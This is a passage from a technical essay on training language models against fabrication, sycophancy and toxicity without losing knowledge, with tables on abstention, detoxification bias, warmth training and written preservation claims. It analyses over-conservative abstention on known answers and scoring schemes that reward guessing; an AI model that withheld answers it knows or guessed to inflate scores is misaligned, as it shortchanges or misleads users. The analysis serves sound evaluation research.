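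Successful training should make the model keep more of its right answers when the user disagrees without offering evidence. If it also makes the model correct fewer of its wrong answers when the user offers good evidence, it has made the model worse at updating when it should, even if every general benchmark score stays the same.

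## Reducing fabrication without losing knowledge

Fabrication is stating an invented or unsupported claim as fact. When a developer trains a model against it, the main permitted change is from wrong answers to abstentions, which are replies such as "I don't know" that give no specific answer. The training should preserve factual knowledge, so the model should still correctly answer the questions it answered correctly before.

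OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with one right answer each.

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Abstains | 1% | 52% |

The newer model gave about a third as many wrong answers as the older one, and when it answered, it was right 46% of the time instead of 24%. This is roughly what a developer would hope for from training against fabrication, but the figures compare two different models, so they don't show what any training run did.

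With o4-mini as the reference model, the newer model would fail the identity rule badly. Abstentions rose by 51 points, so at least 51% of the responses changed from an answer to an abstention.

The totals are much less informative about knowledge, because they fit any loss of correct answers from 2 to 24 points. The loss is only 2 points if the older model also got right every question that the newer one did. It is 24 points if the two models got entirely different questions right, in which case the newer one also gained 22 points of new correct answers.

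### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

On accuracy alone, o4-mini is the better model by two percentage points. Accuracy gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing can only help. In OpenAI's example, a model asked for someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point if it guesses "September 10" and no chance if it says "I don't know."

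A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Suppose a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −w. If a model's chance of being right is q, its expected score from answering is

q − w × (1 − q)

The expected score of a guess is above zero only when q is greater than w/(1 + w). Without a penalty, guessing is worthwhile whenever it has any chance of being right. If w is 1, the model should answer only when it is more likely to be right than wrong, and if w is 9, only when it is more than 90% sure. The right value of w depends on how much an error harms the user. Even a very small penalty reverses the SimpleQA ranking, since the newer model scores higher whenever w is above 2/49, or about 0.04.

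Training can have the same flaw. If a program gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, a wrong answer and an abstention earn the same reward. Training with a KL penalty then leaves their relative odds on that question unchanged at the optimum, so the reward never moves probability from a fabricated answer to "I don't know". What the model learns on one question can also carry over to others and favor guessing, because guesses sometimes earn a reward and abstentions never do. *KARL* (2026), a study of abstention training, notes that this kind of reward tends to make models more confident and less likely to abstain.

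### A before-and-after table

To find out which answers changed, a tester must ask both models the same questions and compare their replies one by one. *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) introduced a table that sorts the questions by the type of reply each model gave. The example below covers 1,000 questions. Its totals match the SimpleQA percentages, but the numbers in its nine cells are invented.

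| Reference model | New model correct | New model wrong | New model abstains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 205 | 5 | 30 | 240 |
| Wrong | 15 | 254 | 481 | 750 |
| Abstains | 0 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Total | 220 | 260 | 520 | 1,000 |

Only 468 answers, or 46.8%, keep their type. Accuracy falls by 20 questions, but this is the result of 35 losses and 15 gains. The developer should decide before training how to treat each kind of change:

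- Wrong to abstaining (481) is the permitted change, and the purpose of the training.
- Wrong to correct (15) and abstaining to correct (0) are improvements, and also permitted.
- Correct to abstaining (30) needs a limit, because some loss may be an acceptable price for fewer inventions, but a model that abstains on everything is useless.
- Correct to wrong (5) and abstaining to wrong (1) are forbidden. A few such cases will appear by chance even if the tester runs the same model twice, so the developer needs a statistical test for paired answers before blaming the training.

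The 254 questions that both models got wrong show how much of the fault remains. Training should aim to change the answers to these questions rather than preserve them.

Yang and colleagues calculate two scores from the table. The over-conservativeness score is the share of the reference model's correct answers that became abstentions, here 30/240, or 12.5%. The prudence score is the new model's abstention rate on questions that neither model answered correctly, here (481 + 9)/(254 + 481 + 1 + 9) = 490/745, or 65.8%.

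They also average prudence with one minus over-conservativeness to get an honesty score, which is 76.6% in this example. A model that always abstains scores 50%, as does one that never abstains. The average is convenient for ranking methods but unsuitable as a requirement, because a gain in prudence can hide an equal loss of correct answers. None of the three scores includes the five answers that went from correct to wrong. Yang and colleagues use accuracy to detect such losses, but newly correct answers can offset them.

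### Knowledge and lucky guesses

Some of the reference model's 240 correct answers may have been lucky guesses. Suppose it could reliably answer 180 questions, abstained on 10 and guessed on the other 810 with a 7.4% success rate. The guesses would add 60 correct answers. If the new model's 30 abstentions on questions the reference model got right all fell among those 60, it would have an over-conservativeness score of 12.5% without abstaining on any question that the reference model could reliably answer.

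The tester can separate knowledge from luck by asking the reference model each question several times. Yang and colleagues sampled ten answers per question and called the share of correct answers the expected accuracy. In one of their training methods, a question counts as known if even one of the ten answers is correct. That is a low threshold for deciding which knowledge training must preserve. If the model had a 7.4% chance of answering a question correctly on each try, the question would count as known more than half the time, but it would almost never meet a threshold of eight in ten.

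The developer can then apply the limit on lost answers only to questions that pass the higher bar. For questions in the middle, such as a treaty date that the model gets right 70% of the time, whether the model should answer depends on how harmful an error would be. It should answer if w is 1 but abstain if w is 9.

### The best-guess check

When the new model abstains on a question the reference model answered correctly, asking again for a best guess helps to show whether it has lost the fact or only the willingness to state it. Both models should take this test, because the 30 questions in the table were chosen for the reference model's correct answers. Some of those answers were probably lucky, so it would get fewer than 30 right on a second attempt. Suppose it gets 21. If the new model gets 20, it has lost willingness but little or no knowledge. If it gets 8, it has probably lost many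 of the facts. Comparing the 20 with the original 30 would wrongly suggest that a third of the knowledge had disappeared.

Having both models give a best guess on every question would allow a broader comparison. Because o4-mini abstained only 1% of the time, its 24% is already close to its best-guess accuracy. The newer model declined to answer 52% of the questions, and guessing right on about one in 26 of those would raise its accuracy to 24%. The two-point gap in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the newer model has less knowledge.

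The check can fail if training has made the model so cautious that it abstains even when told to guess, in which case the multiple-choice version can help. Yang and colleagues treat correctness as an approximation of what a model knows, so their scores alone can't show whether a model has forgotten an answer or is unwilling to give it. They leave that distinction to future work.

The repair depends on whether the model has lost facts or only become less willing to answer. A developer can often restore willingness by changing the reward or the instructions so that the model answers at a lower level of confidence. Lost facts are harder to restore and may require going back to an earlier copy of the model. But users who ask an ordinary question and get "I don't know" go without the answer in either case, so the over-conservativeness score should still be reported alongside the best-guess result.

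### What abstention training does

Yang and colleagues tested several methods on Llama 2, an open model, in its 13-billion-parameter chat version. They used 8,000 trivia questions for training:

- Prompting involves no training. It tells the model that it may say it can't answer.
- Fixed refusals train the model on its own correct answers to known questions and on a standard refusal for the rest.
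- Stated confidence is the same, except that each correct answer begins with words that express how sure the model is.
- Ten samples uses every sampled answer, but replaces each wrong one with a refusal. A question that the model gets right nine times in ten gives nine correct examples and one refusal.

They also trained a comparison model on the correct answer to every question, whether or not the model knew it. The table shows the results on new questions from the same trivia collection.

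| Method | Prudence | Over-conservativeness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0% | 0% | 73.7% |
| Correct answers to everything | 0% | 0% | 71.5% |
| Prompting | 33.8% | 12.5% | 64.7% |
| Fixed refusals | 47.7% | 9.9% | 71.3% |
| Stated confidence | 58.9% | 10.7% | 73.3% |
| Ten samples | 67.7% | 15.9% | 68.9% |

The ten-samples method abstained most often on questions the model got wrong, but also lost the most correct answers. For the treaty question, its training examples would be 70% correct dates and 30% refusals, which is exactly the permitted change. The stated-confidence method scored 8.8 points lower than the ten-samples method on prudence, but also 5.2 points lower on over-conservativeness, and it kept accuracy almost level. Which method is better depends on the developer's limit on lost answers.

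The limit also has to hold on questions unlike the training data. On a different question set, over-conservativeness rose to 24.4% with ten samples and 13.6% with stated confidence. A developer who had tested only on trivia would have underestimated the loss, especially for the ten-sample method.

Yang and colleagues also tested the model on 1,000 questions that it had generated and whose answers it had very probably already learned. It answered all of them correctly before training. Training it on correct answers to every training question lowered its accuracy on these 1,000 to 87.7%, a larger drop than any abstention method caused. The researchers suspect that training the model to state facts it hadn't learned before taught it to invent answers. Adding facts may therefore be a poor way to protect knowledge.

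On the same 1,000 questions, 9.4% of replies from the model trained with ten samples expressed an inability to answer, but the model's accuracy fell by only 3.8 points. A reply counts as accurate if it contains the right answer, even if it also expresses an inability to answer, so at least 5.6% of the replies must have done both. A tester who identifies abstentions by searching for phrases such as "I'm not familiar with" would count these replies as lost answers, even though they gave the user the right answer.

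#### Rewards for abstaining

Many recent methods use reinforcement learning with separate rewards for correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong answer and r for an abstention, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above r. The developer can raise r to reduce fabrication, at the risk of losing more correct answers.

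*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested different rewards for abstention on several models and datasets. Moderate rewards cut wrong answers significantly without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. *TIAR* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which a three-way reward reduced hallucination rates by 19.1%. But according to *KARL*, methods with an explicit option to abstain still refuse too often and lower overall accuracy. Some of that loss is unavoidable because a model that abstains gives up its lucky guesses, so accuracy alone doesn't show whether the model also withholds answers it knows.

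*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) studies models that search for information before answering. Its method estimates the model's chance q of answering each question correctly and bases the reward for abstaining on 1 − q. Answering has an expected reward of q, so it is the better choice when q is above one half. A fixed reward of 0.5 for abstaining would give the same threshold, but using 1 − q doubles the difference in expected reward between the two choices. At q = 0.9, for example, the difference is 0.8 instead of 0.4. The method also lowers the reward for abstaining when the model abstains too often across a batch of questions, and raises it when the model abstains too rarely.

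That correction has to act early, because a model that abstains almost always is hard to bring back. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) deals with this kind of collapse in training that penalises errors. A simplified model with only two choices, answering and abstaining, explains how it can happen. If a is the probability of abstaining, the effect of the reward on the log-odds of abstaining is

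a × (1 − a) × (reward for abstaining − average reward for answering)

and the KL penalty pulls the log-odds back with a strength proportional to

a × (1 − a) × (current log-odds − reference log-odds)

Both contain a × (1 − a), which is 0.25 when the model abstains half the time but only about 0.001 when it abstains 99.9% of the time. If the reference model abstained 1% of the time, the pull of the KL penalty is about a hundred times weaker at 99.9% than at 50%, even though the model is much further from its reference. At 99.9%, a group of 16 sampled answers will also consist entirely of abstentions about 98% of the time, which leaves no correct answer for training to reinforce. Developers therefore can't rely on the KL penalty to restore known answers after a collapse, and should track over-conservativeness during training, not just at the end.

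### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures knowledge and guessing separately in a benchmark called AA-Omniscience. The original version (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models have no search tools and are told to answer only if confident. A separate model grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

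The partially correct grade covers answers that are accurate but not precise enough, such as "25" when the question asks for one decimal place and the answer is 24.8. The grade is also useful for judging abstention training, because a model may learn to say "the 1640s" where it once said "1648". A developer should decide in advance whether to permit that change, and for which questions.

The benchmark's hallucination rate is

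incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give the right one. On the SimpleQA figures, the rate would be about 99% for o4-mini and 33% for gpt-5-thinking-mini.

Leading models now differ enormously on this measure. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a version from October 2026, lists rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. The highest accuracy, 68%, belongs to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The site also gives a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, which is 54 for Carbon and 46 for Fable 5.1. Together these figures imply the following approximate results:

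| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 59% | 68% |
| Incorrect | 5% | 22% |
| Partially correct or not attempted | 37% | 10% |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | 69% |

Fable 5.1 gives more correct answers than Carbon, but also more than four times as many wrong ones. Carbon is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a correct one does good. Because the instructions discourage doubtful answers, the difference in accuracy may reflect how willing each model is to answer when unsure, as well as how much it knows. A second run that asked for best guesses would help to separate the two.

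A lower guessing rate doesn't have to mean fewer correct answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while its accuracy was 4 points higher. As with SimpleQA, these are different models and the figures are totals, so Astra could have gained ten points on questions Sol missed and lost six on questions Sol got right. The September rates also aren't directly comparable with those for version 1.1 of the benchmark, which dropped questions that had become too easy.

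A year earlier, the most accurate model also guessed often. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that in November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy, at 53%, and a hallucination rate of 88%. When the benchmark launched that month, only three of 36 models had net scores above zero. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that abstained on every question would have scored zero and come fourth.

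A developer can avoid rewarding such a model by scoring knowledge and guessing separately. Artificial Analysis now does this in its overall index, where accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% and one minus the hallucination rate counts for 5% (*Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*). A model that always abstained would get the full 5% for not hallucinating but none of the 10% for accuracy.

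## Reducing toxicity and changing tone while keeping the content

Training a model to stop insulting people or to sound friendlier should change how it words its answers, but the answers should remain at least as accurate and useful for each group of users. Wording and content are hard to separate in training because a score meant to measure rudeness or warmth usually also reflects other things, such as the user's dialect or the topic.

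### The early detoxification studies

Two studies from 2021 measured how detoxification, or training against toxic language, affected the language models of the time. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) used a model with 1.4 billion parameters and scored its output with Perspective API, a classifier that estimates how likely people are to find a comment rude or disrespectful enough to leave a discussion. For 44% of benign prompts, at least one of the model's 25 continuations was toxic.

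The researchers tried filtering the training data, filtering the outputs, and steering the model's activations away from toxicity. The strictest data filter kept only 22% of the documents and reduced the 44% to 17%. Adding the output filter brought it down to 1%.

The strictest data filter also made the model worse at predicting harmless text, raising its loss by 7% on the documents least likely to be toxic. Overall, the filtered model predicted text about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size. Before filtering, the model predicted text about female and male actors equally well, but afterwards it was worse at predicting text about the women. Its performance also fell more on tweets in African American English than on tweets in white-aligned English.

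Human raters agreed that the methods reduced toxicity, but found that most outputs that still had high toxicity scores after strong detoxification were not toxic. Of the outputs from the most heavily filtered model that scored as probably toxic, 30.2% contained the word "gay".

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak et al., 2021) tested four detoxification methods on GPT-2 medium and measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss per token. One steering method raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. With another method, the ratio of perplexity on African American English to perplexity on white-aligned English started at about 3 and reached almost 400 at the strongest setting. People who compared the models' continuations also found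 that quality fell more when the prompt was in African American English.

Even a small change in loss can hide serious bias. Welbl and colleagues prove that if an output filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, it raises the loss per token on a text of n tokens by at most

(1/n) × log(1/ε)

Suppose a biased filter rejects 99% of texts about women. A 100-token biography of a woman could become a hundred times rarer in the output, but its loss per token would rise by at most 0.046, little more than 1% of the model's original loss on such text. A developer therefore has to look at what the model writes as well as measure its loss.

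### How a classifier passes on its bias

Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the examples used to train toxicity classifiers. Annotators who don't know African American English often mark harmless sentences written in it as toxic. Many real insults are also aimed at minorities, so these groups' names appear unusually often in toxic examples. The classifier learns to treat the dialect and the names as signs of toxicity, and a reward based on its scores favours answers without them.

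Suppose a user asks for help with a speech for a wedding between two men. Half of the reference model's answers use the word "gay", and all of them are polite. The classifier flags 60% of the answers with the word and 5% of those without it. If training gives unflagged answers a weight of 9 and flagged ones a weight of 1, answers with the word get an average weight of 4.2, and those without it get 8.6. The share of answers that use the word falls from 50% to 33%, although there was no toxicity to remove.

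### Evidence from current models

Direct evidence on detoxifying current models is scarce. *UniDetox* (2025) tests its method on GPT-2 XL and three models no newer than Llama 2. Recent studies of dialect mostly examine reward models or finished chatbots, so they can show that a bias exists but not which stage of training caused it.

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) translated a standard set of prompts and paired answers into African American English. All 17 reward models tested became worse at picking the better answer, by 4 points on average. For a prompt asking for a partner's iPhone PIN, one model preferred a refusal in mainstream English but preferred the answer that gave a PIN in the dialect version. All 17 also scored mainstream answers higher than their machine-translated versions. But only six scored the mainstream version higher on pairs written by people,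 so some of that preference may be a reaction to unnatural translations.

*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) found a less consistent bias in ten reward models. For programming problems, the models tended to score the same answer higher when the problem was written in standard English. For logic and planning problems, they tended to score it higher when the problem was in African American English. The differences were small. Because the direction of the bias depends on the type of problem, a developer can't correct it by adding a fixed bonus for dialect.

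Finished models still work less well for dialect speakers. On 1,200 reasoning problems, Yang found that GPT-5.5 scored 91.1% in standard English and 88.0% in African American English. In a separate test on smaller open models, the dialect lowered scores by about 3 points, while random typing errors and translation into other languages lowered them by at most 1.2 points.

Safety training may reduce some differences in how models treat different groups. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) reports that models write simpler answers to questions in African American English, and that the gap appears to be larger in a model without safeguards. But training can improve what a model says about a group without changing how the model judges members of that group. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), Hofmann and colleagues found that models trained on human feedback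 described African Americans positively when the prompt named their race, but judged speakers negatively when only their dialect implied it.

The pattern is different for German dialects. Bui, Holtermann and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) that every model they tested was biased, and that the bias was stronger when the prompt described someone as a dialect speaker than when it only quoted their dialect. A tester therefore needs both kinds of prompt.

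### Training models to be warm

Changing only the tone seems safer than detoxification, because the developer can ask for training answers that keep the facts unchanged. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this on GPT-4o and four open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. They told GPT-4o to make the 3,667 replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations warmer while preserving their exact meaning and accuracy, then fine-tuned each model on the rewritten replies.

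The researchers tested the models on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions. Error rates rose by 4.9 points on trivia and by 8.6 on medicine. The effect also depended on what the user added to the question:

| User's message | Extra errors after warmth training (points) |
|---|---|
| Question only | 7.4 |
| Question with admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| Question with an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
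| Question with a wrong belief | 11.0 |
| Question with a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, higher than the average for plain questions. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), the Oxford Internet Institute's web summary of the study, gives an example of a softened correction. Most models reject the claim that coughing prevents a heart attack, but a warm model called coughing "an interesting response".

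Nearly all of this failed to show up on ordinary benchmarks. Scores on MMLU and GSM8K (school mathematics) barely changed, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The models also refused harmful requests about as often as before. A developer who checked only competence and existing safeguards would have approved four of the five warm models.

#### Whether warmth was the cause

Ibrahim and colleagues also fine-tuned the three largest models on cold (direct and emotionally neutral) versions of the same replies. Changes in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, depending on the model and the type of question, so fine-tuning on these conversations did not in itself do much harm. The warm models' shorter answers also explained little of their increase in errors, which was still 7.0 points after adjusting for length.

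Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute this explanation in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They fine-tuned three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 15,870 conversations from the same kind of source, once with the original replies and once with warm rewrites. The table shows the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over the three models.

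| Test | Original replies | Warm replies |
|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −7.0 | −5.7 |
| Trivia | −7.0 | −6.7 |
| Medical questions | −5.0 | −5.3 |

On these tests, warmth added almost nothing to the damage from fine-tuning. Shi and colleagues attribute the damage to the mismatch between long conversations and short factual tests. Another possible cause is that the original replies came from older versions of ChatGPT. Irpan and colleagues found that training Gemini on GPT-3.5's answers made Gemini less accurate.

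Both results can be right. The cold comparison covered only models with at least 32 billion parameters, while Shi and colleagues used small ones, which fine-tuning may damage more easily. A cold style might also improve accuracy by encouraging direct answers, which would make warmth look worse by comparison. Fine-tuning the larger models on the original replies would help settle the question.

A second experiment by Shi and colleagues suggests that tone does matter for honesty. They used 4,803 examples closer in subject to the tests and compared a constantly warm tone with one that varied by subject, such as direct for mathematics and warm for emotional support. On a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, constant warmth lowered three models' scores by 23, 9 and 13 points. With the varied tone, one model gained 20 points and the other two lost 8 and 6. But the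 varied tone also lowered one model's coding score by 11 points.

Warmth doesn't always make a model less safe. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a method that made every tested model both warmer and safer, with a modest loss on MMLU. A developer should therefore test whether only the tone changed, and include a run on the same conversations in their original tone as a control.

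The training data need the same check. Ibrahim and colleagues compared 50 rewrites with the originals. If 2% of all the rewrites had lost or softened a fact, a random sample of 50 would have about a 36% chance of missing them all.

### Comparing claims

A tester can separate content from wording by listing the claims in each answer, including recommendations, numbers, warnings and degrees of certainty. The new answer should keep the correct claims that the user needs and add no false ones. It may drop or correct the reference model's errors. Graders should see only the lists, so that a friendly tone doesn't influence them.

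Suppose a user writes, "I've been so low since Dad's heart attack. If he has another, he should just cough hard, right?" The reference model is accurate but rude:

- **Reference answer:** "That's an idiotic myth. Coughing won't stop a heart attack. Call an ambulance at once."
- **Acceptable rewrite:** "I'm sorry, that must have been frightening. Coughing won't stop a heart attack, so if he has another, call an ambulance at once."
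- **Unacceptable rewrite:** "I'm so sorry. It's lovely that you're planning ahead! Coughing may well help, and you can always call an ambulance if he gets worse."

| Content | Reference | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does coughing stop a heart attack? | No | No | Perhaps |
| When to call an ambulance | At once | At once | If he gets worse |
| Insult | Yes | No | No |

Both rewrites remove the insult, so both would pass a toxicity test, and the dangerous one might score higher for warmth. The identity rule would reject both. Only comparing their claims would tell them apart, and it would also catch a subtler failure, such as a kind and otherwise correct answer that left out "at once".

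### Results by group and topic

An average can hide a large loss for a small group. If 5% of users write in a dialect and the model's accuracy for them falls by 10 points, overall accuracy falls by only half a point. The tester should ask both models the same questions in each language variety and report accuracy separately for each group and topic. Reporting only the gap between groups isn't enough, because the gap stays the same if the model gets equally worse for everyone.

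The paired questions must mean the same thing. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* checked machine-converted questions and found no difference in meaning in 93.7% of pairs. The other 6.3% could matter when the gap being measured is only about 3 points, so speakers of the dialect should write or check the questions.

The same classifier also needs to score both models for toxicity, because two classifiers can give the same text different scores. Perspective API closes on December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, so developers who relied on it will have to score the reference model again with whatever replaces it.

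### When offensive words belong in the answer

Sometimes a good answer has to contain offensive language. A user may want to know what a slur means, need an abusive message translated for a police report, or be studying a novel with a racist narrator. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) found in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* that language models often confuse using harmful words with mentioning them, and so flag posts that quote hateful claims to refute them. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) describes a similar problem with slurs that members of a group have reclaimed, where classifiers react to the word and overlook the context.

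The test set should therefore include requests where quoting is right, paired with requests where the same words would be an insult. A model that always avoids the words would pass only the second kind. Welbl and colleagues argue that a model has no identity and so shouldn't use reclaimed slurs, though they accept exceptions for some applications. Even under that policy, the model should understand users who use them.

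The model should also still recognise abuse. Welbl and colleagues trained a toxicity detector on the internal activations of their most heavily filtered model. The detector's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 0.73, compared with 0.78 for one trained on the unfiltered model's activations. A developer whose model helps moderators should test this ability separately, because a model can stop producing insults partly by losing the ability to recognise them.

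## Writing a preservation claim that permits intended changes

Tests of updating, knowledge and content give separate results, and the developer needs a written rule for which results are acceptable. A preservation claim provides that rule by stating which properties survived training, relative to which model, on which prompts and within what margin. It has six parts, shown here for a training run meant to reduce fabrication.

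| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Reference model | Version 4.1, saved just before the run |
| Prompts | 2,000 factual questions that the training data did not contain |
| Protected property | Factual knowledge |
| Permitted direction of change | Wrong answers may become correct answers or "I don't know" |
| Margin | Best-guess accuracy may fall by at most 1 point |
| Evidence | Both models' answers to every question, with grades from people who don't know which model wrote them |

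A preservation claim is hard to fail if part of it is missing. A developer who hasn't named the prompts can report whichever test went well, and can call any loss small if the claim sets no margin.

The reference model passes every preservation claim because it hasn't changed, so the developer also needs a target for reducing the fault, such as halving the rate of wrong answers.

### Listing permitted changes before training

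A developer who doesn't list the intended changes before training can later describe almost any damage as intended. Ma and colleagues trained a Llama model to hold firm on fact checking. It gave in less often, but it also updated far less from good references. Without a list, a developer could present both changes as greater independence. If the list permitted only the first change, the second would clearly be damage.

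Each entry in the list of permitted changes has to be narrow. "The model may become more honest" is too broad because it could cover blunter feedback, more abstentions and even rudeness. A usable entry specifies a behaviour, the prompts on which it may change, and the direction of the change, for example "When a user disputes a correct answer without giving evidence, the model may keep its answer more often."

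Developers can't foresee every good side effect, so a narrow list of intended changes will sometimes omit a welcome one. The claim doesn't have to forbid such a change, but someone should examine it before release.

#### A parallel in knowledge editing

Researchers who edit single facts in a trained model face a similar problem. The usual tests checked that the edited model gave the new fact, in several wordings, and that unrelated facts stayed the same. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, pointed out that a new fact also has consequences, which they called ripple effects. If an edit moves the footballer Lionel Messi from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami, the model's answers about his league and country of residence should change too.

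Their benchmark contains about 5,000 edits and six kinds of test, four for facts that should change and two for facts that should stay the same. If an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, for example, the model should also name Prince as that person's sibling, but still give the same answers about Prince's mother and other siblings. The editing methods they tested could change the chosen fact but often failed to update other facts that depend on it. A rule that only the edited fact may change would have counted those failures as successes.

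Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, list both kinds of fact for every edit and calculate two rates:

updated = linked facts with the right new answer / all linked facts

disturbed = independent facts that went from right to wrong / all independent facts

On average, five methods for editing GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, updated 62.5% of the facts that should have changed and disturbed 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same. A single count of changed answers would have combined the corrections with the unwanted changes.

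An editor can work out most of both lists by logic, but not whether blunter feedback on a beginner's poem is part of curing sycophancy or damage to the model's tact. The developer has to decide that before training.

#### Two legal precedents

US law already lets makers of medical devices get changes approved in advance. Under the U.S. Code's *Predetermined change control plans for devices*, a change to an approved device needs no further application if it is consistent with an approved plan. For devices that use AI, nonbinding guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration recommends that the plan describe the changes, the method for developing and validating them, and their likely impact (*Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, 2025). A change outside the plan still needs a new submission, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025).

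*Understanding the FDA's New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software* (Jha) summarises an example from the guidance that has nearly the same structure as a preservation claim. A manufacturer may retrain a patient monitor to give fewer false alarms, provided that its sensitivity falls by no more than a limit set in advance, called a non-inferiority margin. Reducing false alarms is the permitted change, and sensitivity is the protected property.

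The EU's AI Act has a narrower rule for high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. But if a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider predetermined and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial (European Commission's *Article 43*, paragraph 4). According to the European Commission's *Recital 128*, that assessment must have covered those changes too. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a July 2026 amendment, did not change paragraph 4 but moved the start of the high-risk requirements to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

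Both rules allow a product to change without a new review, but only relative to a version that someone has assessed. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the European regulation think tank CERRE, points out that general-purpose systems generally lack such a baseline. A chatbot developer has to create one by recording the reference model's results before training. No regulator approves the developer's list of permitted changes, but the developer can give a dated copy to someone outside the training team.

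A declared change can still cause damage elsewhere. In one of CERRE's examples, a software provider updates a system that a hospital uses to score patients' risk before surgery. The update follows a declared plan and makes the scores more accurate for elderly patients. A second system uses those scores to set its alarm thresholds, and it may now work less well even though nobody has altered it. Companies that build software on a language model face the same risk, so a preservation claim should include prompts from such software.

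### Five forms of claim

The protected property determines which form of claim is suitable. A single training run will usually need several.

#### A floor on a score

new score ≥ reference score − margin

A floor suits competence and instruction-following, where higher scores are better. If the reference model scores 82 on school mathematics and the margin is 1 point, the new model must score at least 81, and it may score 95. Yuan's limit of 5 points in either direction would have failed a model that gained 6.

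Gains on some questions can offset losses on others, so a developer who cares about a particular subject or group of users needs a separate floor for it.

#### A one-way limit on a fault

new fault rate ≤ reference fault rate + margin, for each group of prompts

A limit on increases alone suits faults that the training run isn't meant to fix. Training against sycophancy could make a model ruder, so the developer might let the rate of insults fall freely but rise by no more than 0.1 points. This is mathematically the same as setting a minimum share of answers without the fault.

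A model can meet this limit without doing anything useful. For example, a model that refuses every request never insults anyone, so the developer should also set a minimum for helpful answers.

#### Limits on the cells of a before-and-after table

answers that went from correct to wrong / reference model's correct answers ≤ a

answers that went from correct to abstaining / reference model's correct answers ≤ b

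These limits suit training against fabrication. In the example of 1,000 questions, 2.1% of the reference model's correct answers became wrong and 12.5% became abstentions, so the new model would exceed limits of 1% and 10% respectively.

A table of this kind doesn't record changes within a cell. For example, if an answer loses its safety warning but stays correct, it counts as correct both before and after.

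#### The same distribution within a class

Some answers to a prompt are equally good, such as two accurate explanations in different words. The developer can group them into a class C and require that their relative frequencies stay the same:

p(y | C) = p₀(y | C) for every answer y in C

Here p(y | C) is the new model's probability of giving answer y when its answer falls in class C, and p₀(y | C) is the same probability for the reference model. Training with a KL penalty has this property at its optimum if all answers in a class earn the same reward. In practice, the developer would accept a small divergence.

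The total KL divergence from the reference model splits into two parts:

KL(p ‖ p₀) = KL between the shares of the classes + Σ p(C) × KL within class C

In case A of the Great Wall example, the classes are corrections and agreeing answers. The total divergence was 0.448, all of it from the shift towards corrections and none from changes within classes. Limiting only the divergence within classes would therefore let the model correct more users, while limiting the total would restrict that shift. The developer can also leave classes of bad answers out of the limit, since nobody needs to preserve the old mixture of flattering replies.

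This form is useful for protecting style or the variety of good stories. But the mixture can still change when the classes differ, as in case B, where answers became longer overall. If users care about length, the claim also needs a limit on length across all answers.

#### The closest model that meets a constraint

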